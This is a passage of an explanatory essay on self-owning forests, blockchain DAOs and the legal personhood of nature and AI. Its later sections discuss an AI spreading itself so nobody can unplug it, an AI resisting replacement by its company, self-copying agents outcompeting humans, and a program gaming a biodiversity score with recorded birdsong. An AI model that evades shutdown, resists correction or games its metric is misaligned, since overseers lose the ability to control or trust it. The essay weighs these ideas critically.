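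Anyone can join the council by buying an NFT for 0.08 to 0.1 ether. Each NFT is an artwork linked to a patch of forest of about 9.5 by 12.4 metres, but the buyer doesn't own the ground. To vote, the buyer has to lock up the NFT so that it can't be sold, which keeps speculators who want to resell quickly from voting. A rich supporter can presumably still buy several NFTs and get several votes, as in Botto.

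The association must carry out the council's decisions if they are legal and fit the project's mission, so its board has some power to refuse. A smaller group of ordinary members, who must prove their identity, pay 50 euros a year and attend meetings, appoints the board. People therefore decide at every stage, and no AI makes decisions for the forest. Three wildlife cameras, which The Elysian dates to mid-2024, post pictures of deer, boar and foxes to an online channel, but they don't control a budget.

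This forest is much more modest and practical than the one in the white paper. It has land, a legal owner and no debt to pay off by logging. Seidler defends the arrangement by arguing that collective ownership is "the closest to non-ownership" as a way to protect something from outside influence.

The new model has a different financial weakness. Unlike wood, which regrows, each patch can be sold only once. A hectare contains about 85 patches, so selling all of them at 0.08 ether each would raise roughly 6.8 ether. After that, the forest will need membership fees, donations or more land to sell as patches. Peaster reports that all the money from sales goes towards buying and managing forest, so expansion depends on continued demand for the NFTs.

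### The Sovereign Nature Initiative

Supporters of McConaghy's essay changed in a similar way, but faster. Nature 2.0, an Amsterdam meetup group named after the essay, aimed to create "ownerless ecosystems". The Sovereign Nature Initiative began with much the same aim. According to A Certain Everything, it was to be a DAO without a central governing body, in which every member could propose projects and vote on them. In the extracts of the essay at P2P Foundation, McConaghy mentions it as a group that particularly emphasized ecosystems governing themselves.

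It later became a Dutch non-profit foundation. In *SNI How to ReFi without Carbon Credits with Andrea Leiter*, Leiter, a legal scholar and one of its founders, told Dávila that a single philanthropist funded its first experiments and that McConaghy and Ocean Protocol were big supporters. For two years it mostly ran hackathons, short events at which programmers worked on problems set by conservation groups. It held one at a former shipyard in Amsterdam where plants clean the polluted soil, and another with the Kenya Wildlife Trust.

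These led to a way to raise money for people who already protected wildlife. Sovereign Nature Initiative's *Introducing DEEP (Decentralised Ecological Economics Protocol)* (2023) describes a system that links data about real animals and places to digital goods. Selling these goods raises money for the conservation group and gives buyers something more interesting than a donation receipt.

The projects raised very uneven amounts. Bloemink (2024), in *Lion avatars and parkranger outfits*, reports that 400 players of an online game collected lion avatars linked to data on real Kenyan lions, raising 76,000 euros for the Kenya Wildlife Trust in four hours. Another project sold more than 120,000 virtual items, such as a park ranger's outfit, in a game partly inspired by a Congolese national park. Google took 30% of the proceeds, and nobody had been clear about what the game's currency was worth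 in real money. The charity received $2,500, or about two cents per item. Together, all the projects raised roughly 160,000 euros.

Some critics complained that the money went to human organisations. Leiter replied that the initiative chose grassroots groups, and that wildlife would not recover unless local people benefited too. That is a reasonable way to run a conservation charity, but the lions still don't have a wallet or land of their own, or any say in decisions.

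The Sovereign Nature Initiative ceased to exist in its current form on 30 November 2024, as it had announced in *A Chapter Closes, The Mission Lives On*. Its team thought it had been ahead of its time. The website stays up as an archive, and the Kenya Wildlife Trust and the other partners are carrying on without the initiative.

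## Who would control a self-owning forest

terra0 and the Sovereign Nature Initiative both ended up with people in charge of the land and the money. McConaghy's essay heads the other way, towards ecosystems with no human stewards, and treats several rulings and laws as first steps. The extracts at P2P Foundation name three: Colombia's recognition of the Amazon, New Zealand's recognition of a major river, and the Lake Erie bill of rights. None of them removed the stewards, and a court has since struck one of them down.

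### Rights that people exercise

Legal personhood is the capacity in law to hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts and sue. Companies, ships and towns have it. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two theories of personhood. On the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a person. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and duties, and an entity can have only some of them. The bundle theory fits McConaghy's examples better, since the forest, the river and the lake received very different sets of rights and duties.

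The Colombian ruling of April 2018 was about the Amazon rainforest, although McConaghy writes of the rights of the Amazon River. In the Supreme Court of Colombia's *STC4360-2018* (2018), 25 plaintiffs aged 7 to 25 complained that the government had failed to stop deforestation, which took 70,074 hectares of the Colombian Amazon in 2016. They used a tutela, a procedure that protects the fundamental rights of individuals, so their case rested on harm to their own lives and health. They won. According to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *Colombia Supreme Court Case*, the court also declared the Colombian Amazon "an entity subject to rights", entitled to protection and restoration by the state. This status falls far short of owning its land. ESCR-Net's *STC 4360-2018* reports that the court ordered plans, due within four or five months, to bring net deforestation to zero, and that the deadlines had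 passed by early 2019 without the government meeting them.

The Whanganui River got much more from the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*, which settled historical Māori claims and made the river a legal person. The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, and it has a fund. But private property rights in the river continue, and the Act gives it no new rights over its water or fish. The Act requires two people to exercise the river's powers and serve together as its "human face". The iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river nominate one, and the government nominates the other. An AI could advise them, but it could not replace them unless Parliament changed the Act.

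Te Urewera, an 821-square-mile forest in New Zealand and the ancestral homeland of the Tūhoe people, is a better precedent for Nature 2.0. A 2014 Act made the forest a legal person that holds title to itself, as *Whanganui Personhood* (2017) explains. This happened two years before terra0 published its white paper, and it took no blockchain or token sale. Te Urewera too acts through people, in this case a board of guardians.

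Toledo's voters passed the Lake Erie bill of rights with 61 percent in favor, according to Michigan Public's *Lake Erie Bill of Rights appeal dropped* (2020). The measure let the city or any resident sue polluters on the lake's behalf. A farm business took Toledo to court over it. McConaghy credits the state of Ohio with the measure, but the state joined the case on the farm's side, as the Ohio Attorney General's *Federal Judge Invalidates Lake Erie Bill of Rights* (2020) confirms. In February 2020 a federal judge struck the measure down because it was too vague and went beyond a city's powers. Toledo appealed but later dropped the appeal.

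### A company with no members

McConaghy also thinks an AI DAO could gain rights under existing law. The best-known argument for this comes from the American law professor Shawn Bayern, although McConaghy may have had another route in mind. *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019) relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose founders can write almost any rules for running it. For a forest, the method would work like this.

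1. A person founds an LLC, becomes its only member and transfers the forest to it.
2. The operating agreement, which is the company's rulebook, gives legal effect to a program's decisions.
3. The agreement also overrides a default rule, common to many states, that an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members.
4. The founder leaves.

The company now has no members, and the program can buy, sell and sue through it. terra0 had a similar aim for a tree in New York, and planned for the artists to hand back their shares.

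Lawyers tend to tell Bayern that a court would find a company with no members absurd. Bayern asks who would bring the case, since somebody who has sold a house to such a company has been paid and has little to complain about. Bayern also argues that banning memberless companies would achieve little, because a company whose one member has promised never to interfere would work in much the same way. The second argument is stronger than the first, because a forest has neighbours, a tax bill and logging contracts, so plenty of people would have reasons to sue, and a judge might well put a person in charge.

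Even if the method works, a company owns the forest, as it might own a mine, so the forest doesn't own itself. Whoever wrote the company's operating agreement chose the program that runs the company.

### Laws against trees that own themselves

In the 2016 essays excerpted in *AI DAOs*, McConaghy guessed that a rich ArtDAO would be so hard to tax that governments might start to recognise AIs as people. Some American states have instead denied AIs legal personhood, starting with Idaho in 2022. Liebman reports that the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about trees that own themselves. When a colleague asked whether this was causing problems in Idaho, Nichols said no and called the bill "proactive".

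The Utah Legislature followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids any government body to grant or recognise personhood in artificial intelligence, land, bodies of water or plants. The law therefore covers both halves of Nature 2.0, the AI and the natural world. An animal-rights group has challenged it in court.

Other states may do the same. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine have introduced or passed such laws, and Oklahoma's House approved its bill by 94 votes to 2. A Washington state legislator proposed a ban three months after voters in Everett gave the Snohomish River legal rights. The Regulatory Review lists North Dakota among the states with a ban, but Liebman points out that legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill.

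These laws may do little to stop Bayern's company, because the legal person in that scheme is the LLC, and Idaho's law expressly protects the status of companies. A stricter Ohio bill, still pending in mid-2026, would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a decision-making role in a company, according to News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*.

McConaghy's supporters can fairly reply that a forest doesn't need personhood of its own, because an association can hold the land, as in Reesdorf. A willing parliament can also grant a forest legal personhood, as New Zealand's did. But people act for the forest in both cases, and American legislators are making it harder for a forest to act without them.

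### Choosing the forest's goals

The vagueness at issue in the Lake Erie ruling matters for programs too, because a program that maximises something needs a far more exact target than a court does. The measure gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve", but the National Agricultural Law Center's *Turning the Tides* explains that it never indicated what conduct would infringe this right. The measure also promised Toledo's citizens a "clean and healthy environment" without explaining what counted as clean or healthy, so a farm could reasonably fear that spreading fertilizer was a violation.

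Suppose, with invented figures, that a program has to choose between two plans for a wood. If it leaves the old mixed trees alone, they absorb 3 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year and shelter 40 species of birds. If it replants with spruce, the land absorbs 6 tonnes but has only 15 species. The program scores each plan with a weight, w, for carbon:

score = w × (carbon ÷ 6) + (1 − w) × (bird species ÷ 40)

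If w is 50%, the old wood scores 0.75 and the spruce 0.69. At 60%, the spruce scores 0.75 and the old wood 0.70, so whoever chooses w decides whether the old trees survive.

The choice of sensors matters just as much. Microphones can identify birds by their calls but can't detect the fungi in the soil, so a program that relies on them would give the fungi no weight. It could also raise its score by playing recorded birdsong through a loudspeaker, even if the number of birds stayed the same.

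A language model could follow a written instruction instead of the formula. Under the Whanganui Act, for example, the river's two representatives must protect its "health and well-being", which covers environmental, social, cultural and economic health, and they decide how to weigh these against each other. How a model weighed them would depend on how its developer had trained it, so the forest's policy might change whenever somebody replaced the model.

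Some critics object to making a forest an economic actor at all. The Avery Review describes how the enclosure movement of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries turned shared woodland into private property, and how Karl Marx objected in 1842 when Prussia treated people who took felled wood as criminals. A forest that owns itself is still private property, and a program that sells logging licences has the same incentive as any landlord to keep out people who don't pay.

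People who live in or near a forest may also want a say in its goals. Colombia's Constitutional Court took this into account in 2016, when it recognised the Atrato River as a legal subject. *Constitutional Law, Ecosystems, and Indigenous Peoples in Colombia* describes how the court tied the river's rights to those of the Indigenous and Afrodescendant communities there and set up a system of shared governance. Those communities can't ask the river whether they have understood its interests, but unlike a programmer in Berlin, they have to live with the results.

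The best reply to these objections is that people already manage forests for money, often with narrower aims. A program that counted carbon, birds and timber would account for more than a company that counts only timber, and anyone could read its formula on the blockchain. This argument is convincing for a commercial plantation, but much less so for a national park or a community forest, whose managers already have several aims and can change their minds. A fixed formula would also become outdated. If drought made the land unsuitable for spruce, a rule to maintain the spruce would do harm until somebody changed it, and anyone who could change it would control the forest.

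### An AI that nobody can unplug

McConaghy warned in the 2018 essay that people might hand control to the bots by accident, and has since become more worried. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, McConaghy expects AI a thousand times smarter than people within three to ten years, and says it might not respect people's rights, just as people don't respect the rights of ants. McConaghy won't estimate the chance that it would respect them, suggesting only that it could be 10% or 90%.

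McConaghy thinks people could not stop a superintelligent AI by unplugging it, because it would be clever enough to spread itself across many computers, as Bitcoin does. In 2018 he saw this resilience as a reason to build self-owning things on blockchains, but in the interview he treats it as a reason to fear them.

McConaghy's support for ownerless agents is hard to reconcile with this fear. He defends ownerless agents by arguing that nobody can stop the AI race between America and China, and that a world of many AIs could be healthy because they would keep each other in check, like the branches of the American government. But he concedes in his slides that letting everybody build AI "doesn't mitigate AI overtaking". A thousand AIs might prevent any one of them from taking over and still leave very little for people. His solution is to enhance humans with brain-computer interfaces until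 they can compete with AIs.

A self-owning forest is less frightening than a self-owning trading bot. The forest can't move, and it needs courts to protect its title, so a government that disliked how its software ran it could take the land away. A bot that holds only cryptocurrency gives a court much less to seize. The law review article *Algorithmic Entities* argues that legal entities with no human controllers greatly increase the threat from AI. That seems right, at least for the bot, because the law restrains companies partly by fining or imprisoning the people who run them, and it can't do that when no people are in charge.

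### The case for letting AI own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, come close to the opposite conclusion. They consider AI that is at least as capable as people and has somewhat different goals. Under current law, it would be a company's property. If it shared 40% of the company's goals, the company would want to replace it with an AI that shared 80%. The AI would therefore have a reason to resist, and people would have a reason to strike first.

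Invented scores show the problem. In each box, the first number is the humans' score and the second is the AI's.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI does, humans score more by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and score 1 each, when they would have scored 3 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

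Now suppose the two sides can trade, and trade is worth 4 extra points to each if both keep the peace. The top left box becomes 7, 7. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 5, so it is now worse than keeping the peace.

To trade, an AI needs the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue. People might then give it computing power in return for a cancer cure, and a court could enforce the deal. Salib and Goldstein don't think a court could enforce a general promise of peace, since after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. They also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable.

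Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. In the hypothetical game, a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not prevent every conflict. But an AI with property has something to lose, and this partly answers the worry that nobody could punish an empty company.

Salib and Goldstein's argument supports Nature 2.0 less than it first appears to. They want to make peace with powerful AIs that companies are trying to build anyway, which doesn't require anyone to create more AIs without owners. A forest's program can be quite simple, and the easiest way to avoid a conflict with it is to keep a human owner who can correct it.

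### Machines with no shareholders

People could also lose out without any violence. *Composable latent spaces, BCIs, modular minds* (2023) predicts that AI agents able to modify and copy themselves will evolve, and that the most successful copiers will multiply until computing power runs out. Humans could not compete, because they need more energy and take far longer to reproduce. The agents could outbid people for land and electricity without breaking a law or a contract.

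Salib and Goldstein reply that human work may keep its value for longer than many expect, even if AI becomes better at everything. Their argument depends on comparative advantage. If an AI earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs and could do a bookkeeper's hour of work in thirty minutes, using it for bookkeeping would cost $500 in lost drug design, so hiring the bookkeeper makes sense at any wage below $500 an hour. But this works only while AI time is scarce. If another copy of the AI costs $1 an hour to run, it can do the bookkeeper's hour of work for 50 cents, and few people could live on that wage.

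Self-owning machines would make the problem worse. When an ordinary company replaces its staff with AI, its shareholders, including some pension savers, still receive the profits. A self-owning machine has no shareholders, so its profits reach people only if its program gives them away, as in McConaghy's basic income scheme, or if a government manages to tax it. If a self-owning forest spent its profits on more land, people could at least walk there. A self-owning data centre that did the same would take land and electricity without paying anyone a dividend.
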